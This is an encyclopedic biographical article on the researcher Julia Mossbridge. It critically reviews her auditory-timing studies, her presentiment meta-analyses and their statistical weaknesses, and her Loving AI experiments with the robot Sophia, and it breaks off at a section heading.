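# Julia Mossbridge: scientific career, precognition research and work on AI

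## Education, research posts and organisations

Julia Mossbridge (born 1969) is an American scientist and author who has worked on hearing, precognition and artificial intelligence. Her doctorate, from Northwestern University in Illinois, was on the perception of sound. Much of her later research has been on precognition, the claimed ability to obtain information about future events that nobody could have inferred. Its existence is disputed. In the mid-2010s Mossbridge began working with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and the company Hanson Robotics on whether a robot could help people feel unconditional love, by which she means loving and feeling loved without needing anything to change.

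An interest in time connects Mossbridge's hearing research to her precognition research. As a graduate student, she studied how the auditory system handles the order and synchrony of sounds. Her postdoctoral work led her to look for the mechanisms of precognition, according to *Julia Mossbridge*, a biography on the website of the Stimson Center, a Washington foreign-policy institute. *Julia Mossbridge*, an entry in the Society for Psychical Research's online Psi Encyclopedia, dates the interest much earlier, saying she had recorded her dreams daily since childhood. Both accounts can be true, since a private interest may begin long before a research programme.

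Mossbridge came to AI through a later job as director of the Innovation Lab at the Institute of Noetic Sciences (IONS), a Californian research nonprofit. IONS described the lab as using technology "for both research and transcendence". Self-transcendence is a state of reduced focus on oneself and greater care for others, and later versions of the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs place it at the top. A robot that left people feeling loved would be a technology of this kind. Mossbridge therefore seems to have taken up AI more as a tool for changing human states of mind than out of curiosity about machine intelligence, although she minored in computer science as an undergraduate.

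### Degrees and the years at Northwestern

Mossbridge earned a BA in neuroscience with highest honours at Oberlin College in Ohio and then an MA in neuroscience at the University of California, San Francisco. Her PhD is from Northwestern's Department of Communication Sciences and Disorders, a field that covers speech, language and hearing. She specialised in psychoacoustics, the study of how people perceive sound.

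Mossbridge's doctorate is in neither neuroscience nor psychology, although many biographies introduce her as a cognitive neuroscientist. The label rests on her San Francisco degree and her postdoctoral work, which the biographies describe in different ways. The Parapsychological Association's *Julia Mossbridge*, a member profile last updated in January 2015, places her in Northwestern's psychology department with funding from the US National Institutes of Health. The Stimson Center biography assigns the post to a programme called the Neuroscience of Human Cognition, and AbeBooks' *Julia Mossbridge*, a bookseller's author page, describes it as a postdoc in cognitive neuroscience. All three probably refer to the same position. Big Think's *Julia Mossbridge* more carefully describes her as "trained in cognitive neuroscience".

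The biographies give no years for the degrees. The Psi Encyclopedia dates the start of her research career at Northwestern to 1998 and places both her graduate and postdoctoral years there. *Julia Mossbridge, PhD*, a profile from the Bial Foundation, which is based in Portugal and funds research in psychophysiology and parapsychology, lists her later roles in the psychology department as postdoctoral fellow, research associate and visiting scholar. A visiting scholar usually has a departmental affiliation but no salary from the department. Her affiliation with Northwestern thus continued for years after her work there as a junior researcher had ended.

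Mossbridge was already working in both fields as a postdoctoral researcher. In 2014 the Parapsychological Association, the professional society for research on psychic phenomena, gave her its Charles Honorton Integrative Contributions award. Her profile with the association mentions work on reading comprehension and on how the senses combine information, as well as what it calls "controversial reverse-temporal effects".

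### The Institute of Noetic Sciences

The Apollo 14 astronaut Edgar Mitchell founded the Institute of Noetic Sciences (IONS) in 1973 with the investor Paul Temple and several others. On the flight home from the Moon, Mitchell had felt a sudden sense of connection with the universe, and he wanted such experiences studied scientifically. "Noetic" comes from the Greek *nous*, mind. According to the Psi Encyclopedia's *Institute of Noetic Sciences (IONS)*, the institute mostly paid for research elsewhere during its first two decades. Marilyn Schlitz then started an in-house laboratory, and Dean Radin, a prominent parapsychologist, joined as chief scientist in 2001.

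The subjects listed on IONS's media page include telepathy, energy healing, channelling, the influence of mind on matter and the survival of consciousness after death. All of IONS's projects come under the hypothesis that everything is interconnected and that people who embody an awareness of this gain access to information "not limited by space and time". Precognition would be a direct example of such access. The *2020 Annual Report* (2021) from IONS describes one precognition project, a smartphone game called EveryWhen. The plan was to collect intuitive impressions of future events from thousands of players, average them into single predictions and check these against what happened.

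Few university psychology departments would start from that hypothesis, and the consumer-health website Quackwatch lists IONS as a questionable organisation. A post at IONS indicates what a researcher studies, but it is little evidence of the quality of their work. Arnaud Delorme, a scientist at the institute, is also a research director at the French national research agency CNRS, and he developed EEGLAB, a software package used every day by brain researchers with no interest in psychic phenomena.

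Mossbridge's main post at IONS was director of the Innovation Lab. The AbeBooks biography dates this to roughly 2014 to 2018. The 2014 start may be a little early, because IONS presented the lab as new in its review of 2015, and the Parapsychological Association profile of January 2015 doesn't mention the institute. She certainly had the title by March 2016. It appears in IONS's *Spiritual Technologies* (2016), an outline of an interview she gave to an online summit. The interview covered precognition experiments, a decision-making app and "Transcendence Technology", which gives a fair idea of the range of the job. The lab also co-hosted the institute's third "Hackation", which IONS counted among its ten highlights of 2016.

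She later became an IONS fellow, which is an association with the institute rather than a working position like running a lab. The 2020 report lists a science team of five people and, separately, nine "Global Fellows", including Mossbridge and the biologist Rupert Sheldrake. She was still writing for the institute's blog as a fellow in August 2022.

### Which posts she held when

Mossbridge probably supplied most of her published biographies herself. The Stimson Center, the interview series Closer To Truth and a May 2026 BatGap podcast page, *The Science of Unconditional Love*, all print nearly the same text, including the opening claim that she "focuses ruthlessly" on love, time and technology, so they amount to one source. Pages on which IONS or a university names its own people are better evidence for her posts there.

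The biographies are still useful because each one gives the titles she used at the time. The Aware Show's *Guest Highlight*, from a radio programme, dates from about 2018, when *The Premonition Code* was her latest book. mindbodygreen's *Julia Mossbridge, Ph.D*, on a wellness website, mentions a 2019 book. The Pari Center's *Julia Mossbridge* accompanies two spring 2023 events at the Italian centre for science and the humanities. The Psi Encyclopedia entry is the most recent. Its author, Michael Duggan, has also published on precognition, and he took some details from Mossbridge in September 2026.

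| Biography | Northwestern | IONS | California Institute of Integral Studies | University of San Diego |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parapsychological Association, January 2015 | postdoctoral member | not listed | not listed | not listed |
| The Aware Show, about 2018 | visiting scholar | director, Innovation Lab | not listed | not listed |
| mindbodygreen, 2019 or later | visiting scholar | fellow | associated professor | not listed |
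| Pari Center, about 2023 | not listed | fellow | principal consultant, Blue Sky Task Force | affiliate professor |
| Psi Encyclopedia, autumn 2026 | past research | past fellow | past consultant | past affiliate professor |

Short biographies leave things out, so she may have held a post even where the table has a gap. A biography from the Innovation Lab years on Podbean, a podcast host, already includes her title at the California Institute of Integral Studies (CIIS), a small San Francisco university with a strong interest in spirituality and psychology. It also lists her as science director of Focus@Will Labs, the research side of a company that sells music for concentration. She therefore held at least five titles at once during those years: two at organisations outside the universities, one at her own company and two from looser academic affiliations.

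Some sources give Mossbridge higher academic titles than she held. At CIIS she was an "associated" professor of integral and transpersonal psychology, or an "associated full professor" according to Vail Symposium's *Julia Mossbridge*. The Bial Foundation calls her an "Associate Professor", which in American universities is a regular faculty rank, often with tenure. In San Diego she was an affiliate professor in the department of physics and biophysics, a title that generally goes to someone whose main work is elsewhere. The Bial Foundation's text gives this title correctly, but its headline calls her "Professor", as does the profile *Julia Mossbridge* on Loop, the researcher network of the publisher Frontiers. Neither the CIIS title nor the San Diego one is good evidence of a salaried teaching job. The Vail biography lists her current funders as the Bial Foundation and the Robert Wood Johnson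 Foundation, a large American health charity.

### The Mossbridge Institute and the link between love and time

Since at least January 2015, Mossbridge has also been the founder and research director of Mossbridge Institute LLC, her own private company, not a university institute. According to *Julia Mossbridge*, from the late-night American radio show Coast to Coast AM, its purpose is research and technology for "supporting unconditional love and understanding time".

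Mossbridge invented and patented Choice Compass, a smartphone app that compares a user's heart rhythms while they consider two options. The user meditates on each option in turn, such as taking a job abroad or staying at home, while the phone's camera detects the heart rhythm. Mossbridge hypothesises that the heartbeat reflects feelings the user has not consciously noticed. In her experiments, the algorithm distinguished positive from negative choices more often than expected by chance. However, according to the Psi Encyclopedia, she had decided in advance which choices were positive and which were negative. People facing real dilemmas don't know beforehand which option is better, so these tests don't establish whether the app helps anyone decide well.

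In *What is Unconditional Love?*, an essay for the IONS blog, Mossbridge (2022) explains how she connects the subjects of love and time, and defines unconditional love. Her short definition is a "compassionate connection" combined with the awareness that nothing has to change for a person to feel loved. For studies in which participants had to report whether they felt unconditional love, she and her colleagues used a longer definition, a "heartfelt benevolent desire" that everyone and everything should reach their greatest possible fulfilment, given freely and without regard to merit.

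The short version describes an awareness of being connected, while the long one describes a wish for the good of everything that exists, and a person could plausibly have either without the other. Mossbridge leans towards the second. She classes unconditional love as a motivation, not an emotion, because it can accompany almost any emotion. Someone who is furious can still act out of love, for instance by lowering their voice and explaining the harm done. She calls it self-transcendent because the person who feels it accepts that their efforts may fail and sees themselves as a small part of something larger. Her answer to the worry that so much acceptance would make people passive rests mainly on experience, and she admits that readers may have to take her word for it.

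Mossbridge connects love with time in an exercise she calls love banking. A person who wants to feel loved imagines a sphere of golden light overhead, full of love meant only for them, and lets it flow in. Later, when they feel full of love, they imagine refilling the sphere for their past self. As Mossbridge says, this visualisation requires no unusual physics. But in the same essay she also suggests that future selves influence the present, and she concedes that her evidence for tying love to "practical time travel" is scant. A reader can find the exercise comforting and still reject the claim about future selves.

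### Books

Her books also divide between science and self-help. *Unfolding* (2002), subtitled *The Perpetual Science of Your Soul's Work*, and *The Garden* (2007) came first. *Transcendent Mind*, which she wrote with the psychologist Imants Barušs, is the most academic. It was published by the American Psychological Association, the main professional body for psychologists in the United States; most biographies date it to 2017, a few to 2016. Several of her biographies describe it as the association's first textbook on consciousness that did not assume consciousness to be reducible to brain activity. A mainstream publisher thought the argument worth printing, but that does not mean the profession accepts it.

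*The Premonition Code* (2018), written with Theresa Cheung, presents precognition to general readers as a skill they can train. *The Calling* (2019) is a twelve-week programme for finding one's vocation. By May 2026 Mossbridge's books also included *Have a Nice Disclosure!*, and her website has an interactive tool that responds to anything a visitor types by showing random sentences from that book.

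### Posts in late 2026

Her clearest university tie is now with Florida Atlantic University. Its Center for the Future Mind welcomed her as a new member in its *Newsletter* (2025), after she took part in a discussion of a book on AI and autonomous weapons at MindFest, the centre's conference, that year. The centre, which has since been renamed the Center for the Future of AI, Mind & Society, brings together philosophers, neuroscientists, political scientists and others to study questions such as how machine intelligence compares with human intelligence and how the two can best work together. In November 2026 the university listed Mossbridge as "Distinguished Senior Fellow: Human Potential", among fellows including the computer scientists Stephen Wolfram and Lenore Blum, and separately from the core team and the faculty.

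She is also a member of the Stimson Center's Loomis Council, which offers insights from people in technology, data and foreign policy. Membership is an advisory role, not a job at the center. Companies can sponsor the council as "Loomis Envoys" and receive private briefings.

Most of her other current posts are at organisations she started. She chairs the board of Applied Love Labs, the nonprofit she co-founded as The Institute for Love and Time (TILT), and still runs the Mossbridge Institute. In May 2026 she was also a senior "Data+Intuition" consultant at Tangible IQ. She is founder and chief executive of her newest venture, American Electrodynamics, which has two patent filings. The company aims to build technology on an effect she reports in light particles, in which information would travel backwards in time.

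## Experiments on hearing and the disputed evidence for precognition

In her hearing research at Northwestern, Mossbridge investigated whether people use the same brain process to judge if two sounds start together and to judge which starts first. In principle, a single mechanism could do both. As Arstila, Georgescu and colleagues (2020) explain in *Event timing in human vision*, a detector could compare the arrival times of two signals. A difference near zero would mean that they were simultaneous, and the sign of a larger difference would give their order. But people can tell that two clicks, one in each ear, are not simultaneous when only 2 or 3 milliseconds separate them, while they often need 20 to 60 milliseconds to say which of two sounds came first.

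Mossbridge and colleagues, including the hearing scientist Beverly Wright, investigated the question by training people on one judgement and testing whether they improved at the other. They reported the results in *Perceptual-learning evidence for separate processing of asynchrony and order tasks* (2006). In one experiment, listeners practised detecting whether a low tone (0.25 kilohertz) and a high tone (4 kilohertz) started together. In a parallel experiment, listeners practised telling which tone started first. They trained for about an hour a day over six to eight days and took a test before and after. A control group took both tests, eight to ten days apart, without training.

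The control listeners improved too, so a single session of testing taught them something. The trained listeners improved more than the controls, but only on exactly what they had practised. Training on either asynchrony or order did not help with the other, and neither skill carried over to other pairs of tones or to judgements about when the tones ended (sound offset). The researchers concluded that training changes specialised circuits, each tuned to one task, one point in the sound and one combination of tones. This conclusion depended on the control group, because without it the general improvement from taking the test would have looked like transfer.

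At least some of what listeners learned from training at sound offset did carry over to sound onset. Alais and Cass (2010) point out this asymmetry in *Multisensory Perceptual Learning of Temporal Order*. They don't know the reason but suggest that difficulty may play a part. Before training, their participants needed an average gap of 257 milliseconds to judge which of two stimuli started first, and 426 milliseconds to judge which ended first. Arstila and colleagues later tested 34 students with bars on a screen and found that different factors influenced judgements of simultaneity and of order. They concluded that the two kinds of judgement are partly independent, which is broadly what Mossbridge and Wright had found in hearing.

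### How a presentiment experiment works

Presentiment is a claimed bodily response that occurs before an unpredictable stimulus and differs with the type of stimulus. In a typical experiment, a participant sits at a screen wearing electrodes that continuously measure skin conductance, which rises with arousal. After several seconds, a computer randomly picks either an arousing picture, such as a scene of violence, or a calm one, and shows it immediately. The next trial begins once the participant's reaction has settled.

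Afterward, the researcher extracts the readings from the seconds before each picture, generally between half a second and ten, and subtracts a baseline taken just before that period. The researcher then sorts these segments by the type of picture that followed and averages each group. If nobody could have known what was coming, the two averages should differ only by chance. Presentiment researchers report a slightly larger difference than chance would predict, even though the computer had not yet chosen the picture.

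In a less common version, participants guess which of, say, four cards will appear. The researcher then compares the seconds before they learn they were right with the seconds before they learn they were wrong.

In a review article, *Predicting the unpredictable*, Mossbridge, Tressoldi and colleagues (2014) renamed the effect "predictive anticipatory activity" and distinguished it from precognition in the narrower sense, which shows up in perception or behaviour. They compared it to a stick in a river, which mostly disturbs the water downstream but also causes a small ripple upstream. The analogy conveys the idea but does not explain how the effect would work. They also speculated about quantum processes in the nervous system. Even proponents say that experiments have not clearly shown whether the bodily effect underlies conscious premonitions.

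### The 2012 meta-analysis

The main evidence for presentiment is a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many studies. *Predictive Physiological Anticipation Preceding Seemingly Unpredictable Stimuli* (2012) pooled 26 reports from seven laboratories, dating from 1978 to 2010. Mossbridge wrote it with Patrizio Tressoldi, a psychologist at the University of Padua, and Jessica Utts, a statistician at the University of California, Irvine.

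To qualify, a study had to measure people's physiology before two or more types of unpredictable stimulus, and those types had to produce different responses afterwards. Its authors had to plan the analysis in advance, and software had to mark when each stimulus appeared. The report had to be in English, German, Italian or French and include enough statistics to calculate an effect size, but it did not have to be peer reviewed.

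Mossbridge and colleagues tested whether the difference in response before the two types of stimulus went in the same direction as the difference after them. This hypothesis was more specific than that of most of the original researchers, who had usually looked for any difference beforehand. When violent pictures raised skin conductance more than calm ones did, a study counted as positive if skin conductance had also been higher before the violent pictures, and negative if it had been lower. This was a sensible precaution, because random variation always produces some difference, and pooling differences regardless of direction would almost guarantee a significant result.

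The pooled effect size was 0.21, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.15 to 0.27 assuming all the studies measured the same true effect, or 0.13 to 0.29 if the true effect could vary between them. For most of the studies, the effect size is the average difference between the two conditions divided by the standard deviation of that difference. If the differences follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.21 means that about 58 people in 100 would show a difference in the predicted direction, instead of the 50 expected with no effect. The probability of getting such a large pooled result by chance alone was less than three in a trillion, which effectively rules out luck but not a bias shared by many of the studies.

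The search found 49 studies, and the authors excluded 23, mostly because they could not establish the direction of the response after the stimulus. Most of the excluded studies had reported significant or nearly significant effects, so the exclusions don't look like an attempt to inflate the result. However, the authors also excluded a brain-scanning study by Moulton and Kosslyn that found no effect, because its report lacked the figures needed to calculate an effect size. Researchers who find no effect often report less detail, so a rule like this can exclude their studies even when applied fairly.

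Better studies did not show the smaller effects one would expect if poor methods were responsible. Mossbridge and colleagues rated each study from 1 to 3 on peer review, checks for expectation bias (explained below) and the method of randomisation, then added the ratings with weights of 1, 0.75 and 0.5. The higher-scoring half had an effect size of 0.24, against 0.19 for the other half. The correlation between quality and effect size was not statistically significant, and Mossbridge and colleagues call their weights "admittedly arbitrary". The scale is also somewhat circular, because a study earned extra points for reporting a negative result from a check for expectation bias, and studies with larger effects usually report more about such checks, a point conceded in the 2014 review.

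### Unpublished studies and flexible analysis

Any meta-analysis will exaggerate an effect if researchers leave their failures unpublished. Mossbridge and colleagues thought this unlikely here, partly because the Parapsychological Association has opposed reporting only significant results since 1975. Using trim-and-fill, a method that checks whether there are too few low results to balance the high ones, they estimated that four studies were missing. Adding these reduced the effect size only to 0.17 or 0.18. They also calculated that it would take 265 unpublished studies to make the overall result non-significant, or 87 by Orwin's more conservative formula. The lower figure would still mean more than seven unpublished studies from each of the twelve laboratories they knew had worked on related questions.

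The figure of 87 comes from Orwin's formula, which gives the number of missing studies needed to pull the average effect down to a size considered trivial, here 0.05. The paper's abstract wrongly describes it as the number needed to remove statistical significance. The figure also depends on the average effect in the missing studies, which Mossbridge and colleagues assumed to be 0.001, or practically zero. If researchers were more likely to hold back results opposite to the prediction, that average would be negative. With an average of −0.1, about 28 missing studies, or between two and three per laboratory, would be enough to reduce the overall effect to 0.05.

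Researchers can also produce a false effect through p-hacking, which means trying several analyses and reporting the one that works. Mossbridge and colleagues reply that the original researchers had no reason to favour analyses in which the early difference matched the later one, because most of them were not testing for a match. They also repeated the meta-analysis with skin conductance alone, which offers fewer choices of analysis than brain recordings do. Across 20 studies the effect size was 0.17, with a confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.24. The 2014 review adds that researchers who ran several skin-conductance studies kept to the same measuring period, most often three seconds, even when the results were not significant.

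These replies are reasonable, but they don't settle the matter. The authors acknowledge that researchers may have assumed, without saying so, that the body's early response would resemble its later one, and that this could explain the results. They also understate the choices available with skin conductance. They write in their discussion that only the lengths of the measuring period and the baseline can vary, but their methods section describes studies that averaged the signal, counted separate bursts of activity, calculated proportional changes or used software to sort the recordings. To remedy this, Mossbridge and colleagues themselves recommended in 2014 that researchers register their methods before collecting data and that several laboratories repeat exactly the same experiment.

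### Schwarzkopf's critique

Samuel Schwarzkopf, then at University College London, was not persuaded by the meta-analysis. In *We should have seen this coming* (2014), he set it in the context of the psychologist Daryl Bem's earlier, widely publicised experiments on precognition, which most sceptical researchers had failed to replicate. Mossbridge and her co-authors replied in *We Did See This Coming* (2015). *Investigating expectation effects using multiple physiological measures* (Siller, Ambach and Vaitl, 2015) summarises both sides.

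Schwarzkopf objected that many of the studies lacked peer review. The authors replied that the conference papers had passed formal review, though they ranked this below journal review on their own quality scale. He also wanted more evidence from researchers with no interest in psychic phenomena, which the authors said they had been unable to get. For the 2012 paper, they had asked 14 mainstream researchers for data from experiments on emotion. Four agreed, and two could find their files. One data set gave an effect size of 0.02 and the other 0.34, which was statistically significant by itself. The second result is interesting because nobody collected the data to look for such an effect. But two data sets are very few, and neither came with the trial-by-trial records needed to check for expectation bias.

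Another objection was that many experiments showed about two calm pictures for every arousing one. Mossbridge and her co-authors replied that participants would then do better to expect calm pictures, which made a difference before arousing ones more surprising. This answers only part of the objection, because expectations may change during a run of calm pictures, and a two-to-one mix makes long runs more common. Only a constant expectation of calm would be the same before both types of picture and so unable to produce a difference.

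Schwarzkopf also suspected that reactions to one picture were spilling over into the period before the next. The authors replied that subtracting a baseline should reduce this. It should, but it would not completely remove a reaction that was still fading during the measured seconds. Schwarzkopf's remaining objection was that researchers must always test for expectation.

### Expectation bias

People who have seen several calm pictures in a row often feel that an arousing one is due, which is the gambler's fallacy. Because the computer picks each picture at random, a participant's growing tension precedes calm and arousing pictures equally often when trials are pooled over all possible sequences. But researchers usually average each participant's trials first, and this can create a spurious difference in tension before the two kinds of picture.

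Suppose each participant sees only two pictures, each either arousing (A) or calm (C), and the four possible sequences are equally likely. Anticipation is 1 after a calm picture and 0 after an arousing picture or before the first picture.

| Sequence | Average anticipation before A | Average anticipation before C | Difference (A minus C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0 | no calm picture | none |
| A, C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
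| C, A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C, C | no arousing picture | 0.5 | none |

The four sequences contain four arousing pictures, preceded by anticipation levels of 0, 0, 0 and 1. The four calm pictures have the same values, so both types average 0.25. But a researcher who compares the two types within each participant can use only the people who saw both. Their differences are 0 and 1, so anticipation averages 0.5 higher before arousing pictures, even without precognition. This happens because the comparison excludes the calm picture that followed heightened anticipation, as the person who saw it never saw an arousing one.

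Longer experiments reduce the bias but don't remove it. Under the same rule, the average difference is one divided by the number of trials, so with 25 trials it would be 0.04. The variation between participants also shrinks, but more slowly. If nothing else affected the recordings, 25 trials would still give a standardised effect size of about 0.2, almost the same as in the meta-analysis. The large amount of other variation in real recordings would make the effect smaller. The calculation shows that expectation bias can't be dismissed as too small to matter, but not that it explains presentiment.

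Mossbridge and colleagues took the problem seriously. Mossbridge and Jan Dalkvist, whose simulations had helped to expose it, later co-wrote a recommendation on how to handle it. The usual test is to plot the body's activity before arousing pictures against the number of calm pictures immediately preceding them. If expectation is responsible, activity should be higher after longer runs of calm pictures. Researchers had done this or something similar in 19 of the 26 studies, and none found that expectation could explain the effect. Those 19 studies had an effect size of 0.22, against 0.20 for the rest. However, the analyses differed, and long runs are rare. If calm and arousing pictures are equally likely, only about one picture in 16 follows four calm ones, so a small study could easily miss a real trend.

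The authors also argued that if order effects were responsible, studies with more trials should show smaller effects. They found a correlation of −0.19, which was not significant, but its confidence interval ran from −0.53 to 0.17, so a fairly strong relationship in the predicted direction remains possible. In the simplified example, doubling the trials from 25 to 50 would lower the effect size only from about 0.2 to 0.14, which would be hard to detect in 26 varied studies.

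A cleaner solution is to use only the first trial, because no earlier result could have created an expectation. Mossbridge tried this with her own guessing experiments after finding an expectation effect in one of them. Among 30 men, skin conductance before the first result differed strongly between those who guessed right and those who guessed wrong, with an effect size of 1.49. Among 54 women there was no significant difference. She had not planned this analysis, and the meta-analysis rightly left it out. An effect found after splitting the data by sex is weak evidence until it is replicated, especially since the meta-analysis found no relationship between effect size and the proportion of men in a study.

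Siller and colleagues tested for both expectation and presentiment by having 154 participants steal 10 of 50 items from an office and then try to hide this during a computerised interrogation. They found physiological signs of expectation but no evidence of presentiment. They say their design differs too much from earlier ones to show whether expectation caused the earlier results. They had planned the sample size to detect a large effect, so their failure to find presentiment is weak evidence against an effect of about 0.2.

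### The 2018 update and preregistered studies

Duggan and Tressoldi (2018) updated the first meta-analysis six years later in *Predictive physiological anticipatory activity preceding seemingly unpredictable stimuli*. The update covers 19 further studies with 27 experiments, completed between January 2008 and June 2018. The pooled effect size was 0.28, with a confidence interval of 0.18 to 0.38. This was not an independent check, because Tressoldi co-wrote both meta-analyses and Michael Duggan also wrote the Psi Encyclopedia's entry on Mossbridge.

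The best new evidence came from preregistered studies, in which researchers declared their methods before collecting data. These studies had an effect size of 0.31, compared with 0.24 for the others. If p-hacking had produced the earlier results, the effect should have been smaller in the preregistered studies, but it was not. However, only four studies were preregistered, accounting for 14 of the 36 effect sizes, and their results varied widely. When Duggan and Tressoldi left out the new studies by Mossbridge and Tressoldi, the overall effect fell to 0.22, with a confidence interval of 0.05 to 0.39. Other researchers had therefore also found an effect, but its size was very uncertain.

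The update also had looser rules, admitting studies that used physiological signals to predict an event without recording the body's response afterwards. Comparing the early response with the later one had been one of the main defences against p-hacking in 2012, and it was impossible for those studies. The results were also much less consistent. The share of variation due to real differences between studies, rather than sampling error, rose from 27% to 82%.

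Duggan and Tressoldi conclude that it is time to test practical applications. That seems premature, since they also call for a meta-analysis of only preregistered studies in the same paper. A better next step would be an experiment run jointly by sceptics and believers, with one trial per person and a single analysis fixed in advance. A positive result would be hard to explain by expectation bias or p-hacking.

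### Telepathy and non-speaking autistic people

More recently, Mossbridge has taken up the claim that some non-speaking autistic people are telepathic. In her May 2026 interview with BatGap, she discussed this claim, a podcast that has promoted it called *The Telepathy Tapes*, and the difference between spontaneous and laboratory telepathy. Much of the apparent evidence comes from people who spell out messages with a helper, who may hold the letter board or touch the speller's arm. In controlled tests of facilitated communication, the best-studied of these methods, researchers showed the helper and the speller different pictures and asked the speller to name the one they had seen. The answers generally matched the helper's picture, and the helpers were usually unaware that they were guiding the spelling. These tests don't measure how much the spellers understood, and the findings don't apply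 to people who type without help. But if a helper unknowingly supplies the words, the speller will seem to read the helper's mind, so a fair test of telepathy has to keep the answer from the helper as well as the speller.

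## The Loving AI project and its experiments with the robot Sophia

While Mossbridge was running the Innovation Lab at IONS, Jim Grote told her about a dream. In it, he was sitting in a conference room with devastation outside the windows when someone said, "If only we taught the machines how to love." Grote asked whether she thought they could teach AI to love. Mossbridge tells the story in *Julia Mossbridge interview* (Buddha at the Gas Pump, May 2026). Stone's *Everything You Need To Know About Sophia’s Robot Love* (Forbes, 2018) dates Grote's question to about 2016.

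The project's initial goal was to build a machine that loves. The Daily Beast's 2017 interview with Mossbridge, *Can Your Robot Love You?*, describes the aim as AI with general intelligence and "a radically positive attitude toward life, humanity and themselves". IONS presented the idea as a route to AI safety, arguing that if programmers wrote unconditional love into an AI's utility function, the formula for what it tries to achieve, the AI would not harm people and would let them switch it off. In *Loving AI* (2017), Goertzel, Mossbridge and colleagues imagined everyone on Earth eventually having a robot or avatar companion that offered love and guided their personal growth.

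Mossbridge told Buddha at the Gas Pump that "as far as we got" was trying to build AI, inside a robot, that could help people love. The experiments therefore concern human feelings. They do not show whether a machine can love or whether a loving machine would be safe.

### Partners and funding

Mossbridge teamed up with Ben Goertzel and Eddie Monroe, who were already working on OpenCog, an open-source attempt to build artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's). Goertzel, a mathematician by training, co-founded OpenCog and was chief scientist of Hanson Robotics, the Hong Kong company that makes Sophia. He led the robot's software team, according to *Ben Goertzel*, a profile by the podcast network TWIML. Mossbridge contributed expertise in psychology. In IONS's *Can Robots Teach You to Love?* (2018), she says she joined "not because I'm an AI expert" but because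 she feared AI's future could be disastrous.

The first money came from donors who wanted projects on unconditional love. In *Building What We Struggle to Be*, Mossbridge (2017) calls the sum tiny and says she hardly expected the project to work. *Emotionally-Sensitive AI-driven Android Interactions Improve Social Welfare* (Mossbridge, Mayet and colleagues, 2018), the workshop paper on the main experiments, names the Hummingbird Foundation, which paid through IONS, as a funder. It also lists as funders the OpenCog Foundation, Goertzel's AI venture SingularityNET, and Hanson Robotics, which made the robot. Mossbridge, the lead researcher, also had a role at Hanson Robotics, where she was "lead Robot Psychologist" according to Human Current's podcast page *Loving AIs*.

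### Sophia and its script

Hanson Robotics activated Sophia in 2015. Motor-driven cords under the robot's rubber skin move its face into expressions, and the electronics are visible at the bare back of its head. Sophia has appeared on talk shows and at the United Nations, and Saudi Arabia made it a citizen in 2017.

Accounts differ on how much of Sophia's talk people write in advance. In *Making Friends with Robots*, Marilyn Schlitz (2019) describes a half-hour "unscripted" chat in which Sophia insisted that it had feelings and complained about people who called those feelings unreal. Schlitz, who felt real empathy for the robot, had started the IONS laboratory and was by then a dean at Sofia University in California, where the team ran its second experiment. Hanson Robotics, however, presents Sophia as partly a "human-crafted science fiction character" and partly real science. Thomas Riccio,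 whom the company's founder David Hanson recruited to write personalities for several other robots, calls social robots "inherently performance mediums".

Schlitz had no script, but Sophia's lines may have been prepared. When Schlitz asked how it knew what it was feeling, the robot replied, "My developers and teachers fill me with that kind of data regularly."

There is less doubt about the Loving AI experiments. In *LovingAI*, Griggs explains that she wrote conversations for Sophia based on iConscious, a model of stages of consciousness that she co-created. Mossbridge and colleagues write that the software chose from predefined phrases, sounds and facial movements. Stone points out that this software was different from the code that ran Sophia's public talks.

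### How the software worked

Google's speech-to-text service first transcribed the participant's words. Mistakes at this stage carried over into the conversation. For example, when Zara Stone told Sophia her name, the robot called her "Error".

In the first experiment, a program built on ChatScript, a tool for writing chatbot dialogue, then chose Sophia's replies and the exercises the robot would lead. To choose replies in the second, the team used OpenPsi, the part of OpenCog that models motivation and emotion. OpenPsi keeps a list of goals, each with an "urge level" that represents its current importance. Its rules take the form "Context + Action → Goal Satisfaction", and it picks the action that will best satisfy the most urgent goals.

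If the most urgent goal is to lead a meditation and the participant has just agreed to try one (the context), asking them to close their eyes (the action) would serve that goal. If they sound reluctant, a different rule might have Sophia ask what is bothering them. OpenPsi grew out of a theory by the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner, in which emotions are settings that change how a mind perceives and decides. When Goertzel and colleagues wrote about the robot's emotions, they put the word "experience" in quotation marks and described software adjusting its choice of actions.

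During the dialogue, a neural network classified the participant's face as happy, sad, angry, fearful, disgusted, surprised or neutral. The team had trained it on two collections of labelled faces, one of them containing 28,709 pictures from a Google image search. On a fifth of the training data, which the team had set aside for testing, it was right 63.17% of the time, compared with about 14% for random guessing among seven labels. It may have done worse with people meditating in front of a robot, because they look different from the faces in such collections.

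The last component was emotional mirroring, in which Sophia imitated the participant's expression. The team hoped this would make people feel understood by stimulating mirror neurons, brain cells thought to respond both to one's own actions and to the same actions in others. Mossbridge and colleagues call this an "untested attempt". In the first experiment, Sophia copied facial movements directly, including blinks. In the second, it instead played a ready-made expression for whichever emotion the network rated strongest, with a delay of about two seconds, and no longer copied blinks.

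The paper describes this matching as covering all seven categories, but Mossbridge says in a later essay that the robot did not mirror anger or disgust. The difference matters because scowling back at an angry person and staying calm would be different treatments.

### The 2017 pilot

In September 2017 the team tried the system on ten people in Hong Kong. Participants wore a chest strap that recorded their heartbeat. They spent 10 to 15 minutes with only Sophia and a videographer while the robot led them through conversation and meditation, and they answered the same questionnaires about love, mood and resilience before and after. On average they reported more love, especially towards robots, and a more pleasant mood after the session. Mossbridge reported that every participant's heart rate fell, including that of a man who had written "AI IS FAKE" on his form.

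Goertzel and colleagues called these results "preliminary and inconclusive" because the pilot had no matched controls, although elsewhere in their report they called it "an exciting success". The team also changed the treatment partway through, adding blink mirroring the night before the last three people took part. Mossbridge thought those three felt the strongest connection, but three people are too few to show that blink mirroring was the reason.

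One of the three sat with his eyes closed for eight minutes because Sophia malfunctioned and did not give the next instruction. The robot, which was copying him, had closed its eyes too. The man later described a "transcendent experience", and Monroe suspected that it would have been less profound without the malfunction.

Several participants said they reacted as they did because Sophia had no ulterior motives and was not judging them. Goertzel added that the robot never gets bored or impatient, and that its gaze and imitation make people feel seen. Mossbridge didn't think it mattered that the robot felt nothing in return. She told Baer (2017), in *Can A Robot Teach You To Love?*, that she enjoyed holding her pet lizard even though she assumed it saw her as "a blur that gives her crickets".

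### The two experiments in the 2018 paper

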